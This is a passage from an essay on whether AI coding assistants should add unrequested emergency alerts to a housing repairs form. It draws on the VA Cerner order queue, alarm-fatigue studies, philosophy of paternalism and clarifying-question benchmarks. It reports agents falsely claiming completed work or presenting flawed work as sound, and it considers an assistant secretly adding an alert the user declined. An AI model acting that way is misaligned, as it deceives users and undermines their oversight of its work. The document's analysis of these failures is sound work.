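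Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders, because patients had been asking about appointments that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, including 8,531 for radiology.

VA clinicians did 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm. They classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. The minor level covers delays that caused no injury and did not lengthen a hospital stay. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized.

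Cerner had designed the queue to catch orders that the software couldn't deliver, so that staff could correct them, and the VA Office of Inspector General concluded that it "functions as intended". The inspectors blamed the mismatched locations, the lack of a warning and Cerner's failure to tell users that the queue existed. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue online since at least 2014.

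VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of this account. He argued that the radiology orders didn't belong in the count, because they were for walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. Excluding them would leave 2,512. He also called the backlog a shared failure of process and cited January 2020 records as evidence that VA had known about the queue. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with every radiology order too, and that the VA leader said to have approved the queue didn't know about it before the launch.

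No AI system is known to have had any part in this software, so the case can't show how often coding assistants make such mistakes. The comparison with housing is also loose, because an ordering system's main job is to deliver orders, while the repairs tool can do its main job without an alert. Housing staff also check their queue on working days, so the gas report would wait for days, while some VA orders waited for months.

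The missing warning is a closer match, because it was probably an unstated requirement like the one the housing employee leaves out. VA's old system alerted doctors when they entered an invalid order and didn't let them sign the order. Doctors who had used that system for years had good reason to expect the same from the new one, and nobody may have thought to ask for it.

The queue also didn't show how urgent each order was. One hospital leader told the inspectors that staff had to open the patient's chart to judge an order's priority. Until they did, the suicidal patient's appointment looked like any of the thousands of other undelivered orders, much as the gas report looks like any other repair in an oldest-first queue.

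### Omission with and without notice

By 2022, VA hospitals in the Pacific Northwest knew about the unknown queue and had staff checking it. When a VA official asked the hospitals' leaders whether to get rid of it, they firmly said no. The deputy secretary said they found it very useful now that they knew how to use it.

Knowing about the queue can't fully explain why the leaders changed their view, because Cerner had also removed the mismatched locations and added a warning. Nor did knowing about it solve everything, since the inspectors found 522 orders in the queue across six medical centres one morning in June 2022. But it did let staff check the queue, which nobody at Spokane could do because they hadn't heard of it.

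A coding assistant can make the same difference by adding a sentence when it delivers the plain form and queue: "This tool does not alert anyone to emergencies, and a gas report waits behind older repairs." If the association has no other way to handle emergencies, the employee then has a chance to notice and act before the form goes live. Without that warning, the tenant depends on the association already having another way and using it.

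An assistant that never considered emergencies isn't concealing anything when it fails to mention a missing alert. It's worse if the assistant considered the gas report, left it out and then told the employee that the tool was ready for tenants, because the employee would reasonably take that as a reason not to check.

Users report this kind of reassurance. In 50 of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed (9.1%), an agent confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound. In 86 (15.7%), it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. Al Hasan and Biswas call these claims "deception", but they use the word only to describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended.

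Agents can be candid when something prompts them. In the experiment with outdated instructions, the researchers added one sentence that made agents follow the existing code. The agents then reported the conflicts in all 160 runs, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code. Noticing a missing alert is harder, because those agents could compare the instructions with the code, whereas nothing in the housing request conflicts with a plain queue.

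The wording of the notice also matters. A busy employee will probably skip "Consider adding notifications in future" because it sounds optional. "If a tenant reports a gas leak on Friday evening, nobody will be told" is much harder to ignore. Even then, the tenants and the colleague who takes over the tool a year later won't know about the problem unless somebody passes the warning on.

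## What can go wrong when escalation logic is added unasked?

An assistant that notices the weekend problem may decide to fix it rather than warn the employee. The code takes about a minute to write, but it depends on facts about the housing association that the assistant has to guess. A wrong guess can produce a form that appears to handle emergencies but doesn't.

### How an assistant infers the need

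The words "tenants" and "repairs" in the request strongly hint that some tickets could be urgent, since tenants live in the homes and repairs range from dripping taps to gas leaks. A request for a stationery queue would contain no such hints.

An assistant that has learned from many similar tools can also reasonably expect a repairs form to need safeguards like theirs. Many GP surgeries in England take requests through online forms. Murray Ellender, co-founder of the form maker eConsult, described its safeguards in a reader's comment under *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn* (2025), an article in Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Patients answer structured questions, some answers raise red flags, and the software also searches what they type for words about suicide or self-harm. A software engineer writing for freeCodeCamp, a programming education site,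 built an agent that hands any support ticket about a stolen card to a person.

A coding assistant may have learned from older guidance and could build outdated rules into the tool. For example, the second phase of Awaab's Law, which widens the range of hazards with legal deadlines, comes into force on 30 November 2026, according to *Awaab’s Law in the social rented sector*.

The association's own files are better evidence, if the assistant can see them. A repairs policy or a page from the tenants' handbook might give the number of an emergency hotline. The assistant has to look for these files, but the phone agents that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested often acted without looking. It also has to check the files' dates, because last year's rota may name someone who has left.

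Finally, the assistant has to judge how much harm a delay could do. A dripping tap left for five days wastes some water, but a gas leak could kill a family in that time, so gas reports can justify special handling even if they are very rare.

All this makes it very likely that some tenants will have emergencies, but it is much weaker evidence that the association wants them reported through this form. Some probably will be anyway. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads between patients and staff of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which tells patients not to use messages for urgent problems. With so few threads, the true share could be from about 1% to 12%. So the assistant has good reason to think that something should happen when an urgent report arrives, but little evidence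 about what that should be.

### The feature in pseudocode

Here is what an assistant might add to the repairs form, in pseudocode (a program written in near-ordinary language). The comments mark every value the assistant had to invent.

```
URGENT_WORDS = "gas", "carbon monoxide", "sparks"   # invented
ALERT_TO     = the repairs office's shared inbox    # invented
TIME_LIMIT   = 20 minutes                           # invented
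FALLBACK_TO  = the office manager's email           # invented

when a tenant sends a report:
    add the report to the queue
    if the report contains any of URGENT_WORDS:
        move the report to the top of the queue
        email the report to ALERT_TO
        wait for TIME_LIMIT
        if nobody has acknowledged the report:
            email the report to FALLBACK_TO
```

The code has all five parts of escalation logic, and each invented value looks sensible. It would work well on a Tuesday morning, when the employee could send a test report about gas, watch it move to the top of the queue and see the email arrive a few seconds later.

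A tenant writes at 7 p.m. on Friday that they can smell gas. The tool emails the shared inbox and, twenty minutes later, the office manager. Both emails sit unread until 9 a.m. on Monday. The tenant waits as long as they would have if the tool had only sorted the queue by urgency and alerted nobody.

Some of the assistant's guesses don't appear in the list of values. The assistant has to decide what counts as acknowledging a report, and opening an email is a poor sign that someone is dealing with a leak. The code also sends nothing after the second email. If the employee puts the tool on a cheap web host that shuts down idle programs, the twenty-minute check may never run.

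### Reports that the word list gets wrong

Many people would describe the smell of gas as rotten eggs, but this rule sends no alert when a tenant writes "rotten eggs in the kitchen" or writes in Polish. The engineer on freeCodeCamp found a similar gap in his own agent. Its patterns for catching attempts to manipulate it were only in English, and one ticket contained an attempt in French and Spanish.

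Other emergencies have no obvious keyword. In one example from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, a leak has rotted the joists under a bathroom, and the bath has sunk into the floor above a kitchen that a family of five uses. The ministry classes this as an emergency because the bath could fall through. Adding "bath" and "floor" to the list would catch it, but would also catch reports of a bath that only leaves the floor wet.

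As with mould, the urgency of some other repairs depends on who lives in the home. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government gives the example of a broken window that won't close securely in a high-rise flat with a baby and a young child. The height and the children make the window dangerous, but the tenant may not think to mention them.

The rule also raises false alarms about harmless reports. It flags "The gas engineer left the cupboard door off its hinges" because the report contains the word "gas". If the code looks for those three letters anywhere in the text, it also flags "the kitchen tap needs a new gasket", and the on-call worker gets a message about a routine repair.

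A language model inside the tool would probably recognise rotten eggs and ignore the gasket, but it still couldn't account for the baby unless the form asked who lives in the home. The ministry encourages landlords to ask about vulnerability, but data protection law places special restrictions on recording health information. A landlord's duties under Awaab's Law also depend partly on what it knows, or ought to know, about the household. An assistant that adds a question about asthma has therefore given the association duties that the employee may not know about.

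Whoever writes the rule also needs realistic reports to test it on, and the assistant building the repairs form has none. The engineer on freeCodeCamp came 9th of 1,349 entrants in the competition he built his agent for, but accuracy was the weakest of its four scores. He blamed this mainly on setting every threshold and escalation rule from ten sample tickets.

### Alerts that reach nobody in particular

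Replacing the shared inbox with a real group of staff would not fully solve the problem of the unread email. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), staff at three Swedish hospitals described a similar difficulty with monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's vital signs change. Nobody was specifically assigned to watch the central screens. Almost everyone interviewed felt the whole team shared responsibility, and one doctor said colleagues may not react because they assume the alarm is someone else's problem.

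People can also assume that somebody has already dealt with a case. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024), a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, describes a patient who sent a second online request while waiting for a skin appointment because the problem was getting worse. Administrative staff graded the request as routine because they thought the patient was already under follow-up. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery. The second request left out the patient's history of skin cancer, so the assumption wasn't the only cause.

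This could easily happen with the repairs form. If the tenant writes again on Saturday to say the smell is stronger, the tool sends a second alert, and whoever sees it may think a colleague handled the first.

### Tenants who stop phoning

An emergency feature may also change what tenants do. Someone who smells gas may tick a box marked "This is an emergency" on a form and wait instead of phoning.

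Some evidence suggests that online forms can have this effect. HSSIB found patients in different parts of England who believed they could no longer get care from their GP without going online, and some hadn't sought help when they needed it. Several said their surgeries had insisted on the online route, so the forms alone didn't create the belief. In *Patient Perspectives on Portal-Based Anxiety and Depression Screening in HIV Care*, a patient described using the clinic's website when they couldn't get help through the phone line, and usually hearing back two or three days later.

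However, *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System* (2005) reports a randomized trial in which patients with access to a messaging website phoned their clinic 110 times, while patients without it phoned 126 times. The difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also counted calls of every kind, most of them presumably routine. Nobody seems to have measured whether an emergency box stops people from phoning about emergencies.

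A small calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose ten tenants smell gas outside office hours. With a plain form, eight of them phone and two use the form, so two reports wait. With an emergency box, five phone and five use the form. If the alert reaches someone with probability $r$, then $5(1-r)$ reports wait on average. The box does better than the plain form only if

$$5(1-r) < 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > 0.6.$$

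An alert that works half the time would leave more tenants waiting than no alert. With the unattended inbox, $r$ is zero at weekends, so five reports wait instead of two. The real threshold is probably higher than 60%, because a tenant who phones the gas helpline gets advice immediately, while an alert still has to wake somebody. But if the box didn't change anyone's behaviour, even an unreliable alert would help a little.

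The employee can make the same mistake as the tenant. If the tool has no emergency feature, a manager who tries it might ask what happens at the weekend. A red "URGENT" label can make weekend emergencies seem covered, so nobody asks, and the association may put off arranging a proper on-call rota. The backup monitors that Ferris and Bonilla studied gave the same kind of false reassurance.

### How many alerts would be real?

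Even an alert that always reaches the right person can fail if most alerts are false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reports are urgent, and an escalation rule catches 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. The on-call worker gets about 59 alerts, and only about 15% of them are real.

In general, if a share $p$ of reports is urgent, the rule catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

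$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Urgent reports are so rare here that a small error rate on ordinary ones swamps them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The rule catches all 10 urgent reports | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The rule wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
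| 50 of the 1,000 reports are urgent | 45 | 48 | 48% |

Cutting the wrong flags to 1% roughly triples the share of flagged reports that are urgent, while catching the last urgent report hardly changes it. An assistant that keeps adding words to the list to avoid missing anything will usually add wrong flags, because each new word also matches some ordinary reports.

At 40 reports per working day, 1,000 reports take five weeks, so the worker would get between one and two alerts a day. In the 2005 trial, 73% of the patients' requests and messages arrived outside clinic hours. If tenants behave the same way, about 43 of the 59 alerts would come when the office is closed, and only six or seven of those would be real.

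Fifty false alarms may be acceptable if the tool also catches nine out of ten real emergencies, but only while the worker keeps answering the alerts. If the worker starts to ignore one alert in three, only about six of those ten emergencies will get a response.

### What frequent alarms do to staff

The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, because patient monitors raise so many alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites earlier studies in which over 80% of alarms needed no intervention, close to the 85% of alarms that were false in the housing calculation. Staff can become used to the alarms and respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue.

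*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after the introduction of a manual on handling them. Before, 61.1% of responses were ineffective, meaning nurses silenced, ignored or switched off an alarm without finding its cause, or were slow to respond. The manual seems to have helped, but 53.06% of responses were still ineffective afterwards. Presumably some of those alarms were false and ignoring them did no harm.

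Unrequested escalation logic can add alerts that lead people to ignore a real one. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff didn't notice in time. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

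The Swedish figures are more encouraging about severe alarms. Johansson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from two months, about 85% of them technical faults such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. The busiest hours for alarms may also have been the busiest for staff, so the alarms may not have caused the delays. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were false.

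One explanation is that severe alarms made a different sound, so staff could tell them apart. A repairs tool could copy this by phoning the on-call worker about gas and emailing about mould. If both arrive as the same text message, a worker who is used to ignoring minor reports may ignore the gas report too.

Invented values can produce many of these alarms. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, counted 565,413 alarms from 49 newborn babies in a Nairobi hospital. The monitors used default blood oxygen limits of 85% to 96%, and half of all readings fell outside them, mostly above the upper limit. The study's rules recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who weren't getting extra oxygen, but staff didn't do this consistently. Clinicians had at least agreed on those defaults, whereas nobody at the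 housing association has agreed to the assistant's twenty minutes or its word list, and the employee may not know that either can be changed.

None of these studies involved on-call repairs workers, who would get one or two alerts a day rather than hundreds, so alarm fatigue might be much milder for them. But each false alarm would burden them more, because they have to get out of bed and phone a stranger to check it, while a nurse can look at the patient.

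### Smaller additions

An assistant that wants to add something doesn't have to add the whole feature. Some smaller additions avoid most of the guessing.

| Addition | What the association must supply | What happens to the Friday gas report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with an emergency number | Nothing for gas, its own number for other emergencies | The form tells the tenant to phone the gas helpline at once | Some tenants ignore it |
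| Manual urgent flag | Someone to read flagged reports | It goes to the top of the queue, and staff see it on Monday | Tenants disagree about what is urgent |
| Rule that stays off until staff enter a contact | A person who has agreed to answer | Nothing changes until someone switches the rule on | Nobody may ever do so |
| Fully active rule | Nothing, so the assistant's guesses stand | Emails go to an empty office | Tenants and staff may rely on it |

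For gas, the notice is the safest of these because it sends tenants to the phone rather than away from it, and the assistant can look up the number for the National Gas Helpline. But it won't reach everyone. A GP in Norfolk told Pulse about a man who reported on a non-urgent form that he couldn't breathe, and about a patient who had vomited blood all weekend and mentioned it on a change-of-address form. Another GP told the magazine that notices were not a sufficient safeguard. These doctors were speaking during a dispute with the government over online forms, but the dispute doesn't easily account for the messages they describe. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* suggests a message that patients must see before they can send anything, which should work better than a line of text at the top of a page.

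A manual flag lets the tenant mark a report as urgent, and it catches the reports about rotten eggs and the sinking bath because it doesn't depend on wording. But people have different ideas of urgency. A healthcare provider quoted in *Patient portal messaging for care coordination* said that it was up to the patient to decide what "non-urgent" means. Several GPs also told HSSIB that patients gave inaccurate answers to get the result they wanted, and a reader of Pulse claimed that patients had learned to rate their symptoms six out of ten, because a seven brought up advice to call 999. A tenant with a dripping tap could likewise tick "urgent" to jump the queue. "Can you smell gas now?" leaves less room for interpretation or exaggeration than "Is this urgent?", and a "yes" can bring up the helpline number straight away, so the tenant doesn't have to wait for staff to read the flag.

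The worst guess in the pseudocode is the address that alerts go to. The assistant can avoid it by writing the rule but leaving the contact blank, so that the rule stays off and the staff page shows "Emergency alerts are OFF" until somebody fills it in. Before the rule switches on, the tool can send the contact a test message and wait for a reply, which would expose a shared inbox that nobody reads at weekends. Until then, the form shouldn't offer tenants an emergency box. If nobody ever enters a contact, the association still won't have emergency alerts, but its staff will be able to see that they are off.

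A fully active rule needs much better information than the request provides. The assistant might have that information if the association's files include a current rota and details of a text-message service the on-call team already uses. Even then, the employee should run the first test on a Friday evening, with the office closed.

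## Is an unrequested safeguard paternalistic?

Whether an unrequested emergency alert is paternalistic depends largely on whom it is meant to protect. The employee who finds one in the new repairs tool may call it paternalistic because they feel that the assistant thinks it knows better than they do.

In *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

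- What the party does, or fails to do, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented.
- The party does it only because it believes this will be good for that person.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is a standard example, if its only purpose is to protect the motorcyclists.

### Testing the gas alert

Dworkin calls interference the trickiest condition. Clear cases include force, lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to. The alert does none of these, and the employee can have it removed, but only if they know it exists. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, under which interfering with someone's decision-making is enough. A hidden alert plausibly does that, because the tool now wakes an on-call worker without the employee having decided that it should. The alert interferes much less if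 the assistant describes it on delivery.

The employee hasn't consented either. Dworkin distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against their wishes, and a person who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused. One could reply that the employee agreed to the safeguard by requesting the software, just as anyone who orders a car agrees to brakes. That argument works for saving what tenants type, but not clearly for alerts, which an association with a hotline may not want.

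The alert fails the last condition, because its main purpose is to keep tenants alive. It might also be meant to spare the employee some blame, but Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict. A practical test is to ignore the benefit to the employee and see whether there is still a good reason to add the alert. There is, because it protects tenants. But if the assistant made the tool lock at six every evening to stop the employee working late, no other reason for the lock would remain, and adding it would be plainly paternalistic.

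Even building only what was requested can meet all three conditions for paternalism. If an assistant noticed the gas problem and kept quiet to spare a busy employee the worry, it would be withholding information the employee has a right to, without their consent and for their own good.

### The people at risk

Dworkin's original paper, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with a person's liberty to protect others, but not for that person's own good. The alert protects other people, the tenants, so the principle doesn't rule it out.

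In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic, even though it restricts manufacturers, because the smokers it protects have accepted the risk. He treats a ban on polluting the air differently, because the people who breathe it haven't. Like them, the tenant who reports gas hasn't accepted the risk, having never agreed to wait until Thursday and not knowing that the form will impose that wait.

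So the charge of paternalism towards the employee is weak, but that doesn't justify the alert, which burdens an on-call worker who hasn't agreed to it and gains nothing from it. Nearly all workplace software also affects somebody besides the user. A stock list, for example, affects the customer who finds an empty shelf. If any effect on others were enough, an assistant could add almost anything, so the argument justifies an addition only if the harm is serious and the addition would prevent it, which an email to an unread inbox would not.

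### The accountable person's reply

The employee could accept all this and still object that the decision was theirs to make. Unlike the landlord, who is accountable under the law, and the employee, who is accountable to a manager, the assistant is accountable to neither. If the alert wakes someone for nothing every week, or fails to wake anyone when someone is needed, the association will ask the employee to explain.

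The assistant may also know less than the user. In *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) quotes Mill's warning that outsiders act on "general presumptions", which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for the case at hand. For example, an assistant might presume that repairs tools need emergency alerts, which may be true for most landlords but not for one with a well-staffed hotline.

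I think only half of Mill's argument carries over, though.

Mill trusted people's judgement about their own lives partly because nobody else cares as much how those lives go. When gas is leaking, the tenant cares most, while the employee is at home for the weekend. The employee knows the association better than the assistant does, but the assistant knows the tool better, so neither can judge the Friday evening case alone.

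The reply is therefore strong against an alert that the assistant builds without mentioning it. It has little force against a warning, which gives the employee new information and leaves the decision to them, or against the helpline notice, which commits the association to almost nothing.

### Defaults that nobody examines

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Some employers enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. More people save as a result, mostly because people tend to stay with whatever they have. Metapsychology's review of Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose* mentions a study in which a default plan could raise savings more than subsidies did.

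An employee who tests the repairs form by reporting a dripping tap and then sends out the link has accepted every default in it, probably without knowing what they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar behavior in conversations where an AI system's advice could seriously distort what users did. Users very commonly accepted the output as given, with replies like "perfect". These were severe cases, mostly about personal and professional life rather than code, so they don't show how often people accept software without reading it.

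Sunstein and Thaler use "nudge" for a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. They argue that choices have to be arranged somehow, as with the order of the queue. A tool without alerts also has a default. They use "paternalism" very loosely, for any nudge meant to benefit the person it influences. Dworkin notes that even this usage excludes nudges that benefit others, such as encouraging building managers to fit lifts with braille buttons. The gas alert is closer to that example than to the pension plan, because it mainly benefits people other than the person it alerts.

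In a study of end-of-life care, telling people that someone had chosen a default to influence them made essentially no difference to what they did. This is some evidence that describing a safeguard won't lead an employee to switch it off. Sunstein takes the result to suggest that people are comfortable with defaults. It could equally mean that they barely took in the disclosure. If so, an employee who reads "I've added an emergency alert" and carries on may not have thought about who is on call.

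The assistant's wording can make an added safeguard less paternalistic. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' unstated motives, warns that AI systems often phrase their output with an authority that hides the judgements behind it. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. "I guessed twenty minutes and the office manager, so please correct both" is more likely to get an answer than "Unanswered alerts go to the office manager after twenty minutes", which sounds settled.

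### When asking is paternalistic

Sunstein argues that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic, so asking the employee may not avoid paternalism. People often prefer not to choose, perhaps because they are busy, lack the relevant knowledge, or don't want responsibility for a bad outcome. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because it thinks choosing is good for them, overrides that preference.

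A coding assistant would be paternalistic if it thought the employee ought to think emergencies through and refused to start until they had completed a long questionnaire. But if it asks who is on call because it needs the phone number, or because a tenant could die, it isn't asking for the employee's own good. The question may still be a nuisance, but the paternalism objection is as weak here as it was against the alert.

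Sunstein prefers what he calls simplified active choosing, in which people can either decide for themselves or take a default. The assistant could ask, "Do you want to set up emergency alerts now, or should I leave them off and put the gas helpline number on the form?" Sunstein concedes that even this makes people who didn't want to choose make a small choice.

He also distinguishes choosing not to choose from simply not choosing. An employee who writes "you decide how to handle emergencies" has handed over that decision, but one who never mentioned emergencies has not. Asking for a finished tool probably does hand over details like the colour of the buttons. Even an explicit handover has limits here, because the employee may have no authority over the on-call rota to hand over.

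In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), Sunstein favours defaults where a subject is complex and unfamiliar, and active choice where people understand it well and their situations differ. On that basis, the assistant should supply the list of hazards, because it is the same for every landlord, and ask about the hotline and the rota.

A default fitted to one association is harder to get right. Sunstein imagines a bookseller who knows which new books a customer would want and sends them, with a bill, before the customer orders. He thinks customers might welcome this if the predictions were nearly always correct, but that until then, requiring people to order protects them from mistakes. Adding an unrequested text-message service with its own monthly bill is a similar purchase.

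### What a contractor would owe the client

Human software engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades, and their professional codes put the public first. IEEE, an engineering association, commits its members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly. On a quick reading, this could justify adding the alert.

The IEEE Computer Society's more detailed *Code of Ethics*, written with the computing association ACM, mostly requires engineers to inform people. They should disclose dangers to the appropriate people, report to the client if a project looks likely to be problematic, and make sure the client understands and accepts significant trade-offs. They should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. Specifications also need the appropriate approval, which counts against adding a feature without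 telling anyone. The clause that comes closest to permitting an unrequested safeguard is about identifying and addressing ethical issues, and an engineer can address an issue by raising it.

The ACM code of ethics (2018) gives an example that resembles the plain queue. A reading app can enlarge its text for people with poor sight, but the instructions for doing so are in tiny print. The app meets its technical requirement but is still "an ethical failure". Under the code, professionals must also report signs of risk, but they should assess the situation first because misguided reports can do harm. If an assistant warned about gas leaks when someone wanted a queue for stationery requests, people would soon learn to skip its warnings.

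Gotterbarn and Miller (2004), in *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum*, apply the joint code to an invented case about George, who tests the software for an experimental fighter jet. He suspects that a recent fix has hidden a deeper flaw, but his managers disagree. The test pilot knows the risks, but the people under the flight path have never agreed to them. Gotterbarn and Miller think George must refuse to sign off until he has good reason to believe the jet is safe. They suggest a short delay for more testing, but don't suggest that he quietly redesign the software himself.

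A competent contractor who noticed that the housing client had forgotten emergencies would probably write to them before the form went live, explain how long a gas report could wait, and quote a price for a fix. The contractor wouldn't normally choose someone at the association to be on call. This is partly because extra work means an extra bill, but that reason is much weaker for an assistant that writes the code in a minute. A better reason is that the contractor doesn't know the rota, which is also true of the assistant. The contractor can also ring the client next week to check that somebody read the warning, which many assistants can't do.

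### Forgotten and declined safeguards

Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him, perhaps because he speaks another language, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. Under soft paternalism, the bystander must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross.

An employee who never thought about emergencies is like a man who doesn't know that the bridge he is about to cross is unsafe. The assistant can warn the employee, so it doesn't need to add the safeguard unasked, which would be the equivalent of force. An employee who has thought about emergencies and said no to a safeguard is harder to compare with the man on the bridge, who risks only his own life. That employee is more like a driver about to take a full bus across, because the decision also puts other people at risk.

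The difficulty is telling the two employees apart, because both may send exactly the same request. Other remarks give some evidence.

| What the employee has said | What the assistant can infer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about emergencies | They may have forgotten, or may have a hotline |
| "Keep it simple" | They want few features, but may not have thought about gas |
| "Don't add anything I haven't asked for" | They decline additions, but not warnings |
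| "Emergencies go through our hotline" | They have considered the problem and have an arrangement |
| "I know gas reports will wait until Monday. Leave it." | They have declined, and tenants may have no protection |

If there is a hotline, the employee's answer should settle the matter. The sample rules for an AI model in *SIGMA* (2026) have the model explain risks the user may have missed, then respect the user's choice on matters that are "legitimately theirs to decide". Choosing between a hotline and an alert is the employee's decision in this sense, but leaving tenants with neither is much less clearly so, especially where the law sets a 24-hour limit.

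Gotterbarn and Miller discuss a client who knowingly declines a safeguard. Leikessa Jones is designing a toy company's staff database, which will hold medical records and salaries. She has explained the risks, but the managers choose the cheapest security she offered. The staff have had no say. Gotterbarn and Miller conclude that she should never have offered the weak option, just as an engineer needn't quote a price for a bridge made of shoddy materials. She should now admit the mistake and insist on better security, and probably withdraw if the company refuses. Alternatively, she could tell the company that she will build the better version and charge only for the cheap one.

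Some of this applies to the housing tool. Jones may insist, withdraw or absorb the cost, but the client always knows which she is doing. An assistant that agreed to leave out the alert and then hid one in the code would deceive the employee. The cases differ because even a hidden alert needs someone to answer it, while Jones can build better security without the company's help.

Withdrawing may also protect tenants more than it first seems to, because without the form they would presumably keep phoning. The employee could get the same form from another assistant, but Gotterbarn and Miller reject that excuse in Jones's case because she is responsible for her own work whatever the next contractor does.

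The assistant should also respect a refusal in later work. If the employee turns down the alert because of the hotline and comes back a month later to add photo uploads, the assistant shouldn't put the alert back in. It would have a reason to raise the subject again if the employee mentioned that the hotline was closing.

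## Do coding assistants ask the right questions, and do the answers help?

In tests with simulated clients, coding agents build much better software when they question the client first. Unless encouraged to ask, they tend to ask too little, and many of their questions make no difference to the program. A clarifying question helps the housing employee only if the assistant thinks of emergencies.

### How much the answers improve the software

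The clearest measurement comes from *SWE-Clar*, published in October 2026. Its 100 tasks are based on freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original request and the messages between client and freelancer, then listed what the finished software had to do. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. The agent under test received only the incomplete request and some working files.

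Another AI model played the client. It had the full list but answered only what the agent asked. If the agent asked for everything at once, the client had to ask which part to discuss first. It also withheld special cases until a question touched on them. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked before coding, but none afterwards. It passed a task only if its software passed every test.

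The researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions.

| Model and measure | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

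Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for Luna, and 52% for Flash. The figures for single requirements are higher because each task has three to seven requirements, and missing one fails the whole task. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models tested with questions before coding.

The 6% probably overstates the harm of not asking. The tests run the software in a fixed way, and the agent had to learn details such as input and output names partly from the client. An agent that guessed a different name could fail a test over something the housing employee would never notice.

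The agents also stopped asking too soon, though nothing forced them to stop. By then, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model.

Even a good answer doesn't always lead to correct code. The researchers quizzed a copy of each agent on the requirements, separately from the coding. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, the agent explained the rule correctly in the quiz but wrote a program that failed the matching tests. In one task, Luna said that malformed data should cause an error, but its code turned some malformed data into an empty list and carried on.

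### A client who has never thought about emergencies

The simulated client knows every requirement, but the housing employee may never have thought about emergencies. This is the main limit on what *SWE-Clar* can show about escalation logic. If an agent asks what should happen when a tenant smells gas, the simulated client can look up the answer. The employee might have to ring a colleague, or might discover that the association has nobody on call at weekends. Real users' answers would probably be slower and less complete, and some would be wrong.

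The list of requirements probably also leaves out anything that neither the client nor the freelancer thought of during the job, because GPT-6 Astra compiled it from what they wrote to each other. An agent that asked about such a requirement would get no credit.

But the all-knowing client also hides one benefit of asking, because a question can't alert it to anything it has missed. An employee who forgot about weekends would notice the omission when asked about them, even before answering. So the benchmark probably overstates how much information users' answers provide and understates the value of asking about something the user has overlooked.

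In the real Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because some clients only remembered them when they saw part of the software working. The housing employee might likewise think of gas only after the form is live.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

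*SWE-Clar* told its agents to ask questions, so its results can't show whether an agent would ask without being told to. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tested that directly. It started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually do, half of them changes to existing software and half questions to answer from a database.

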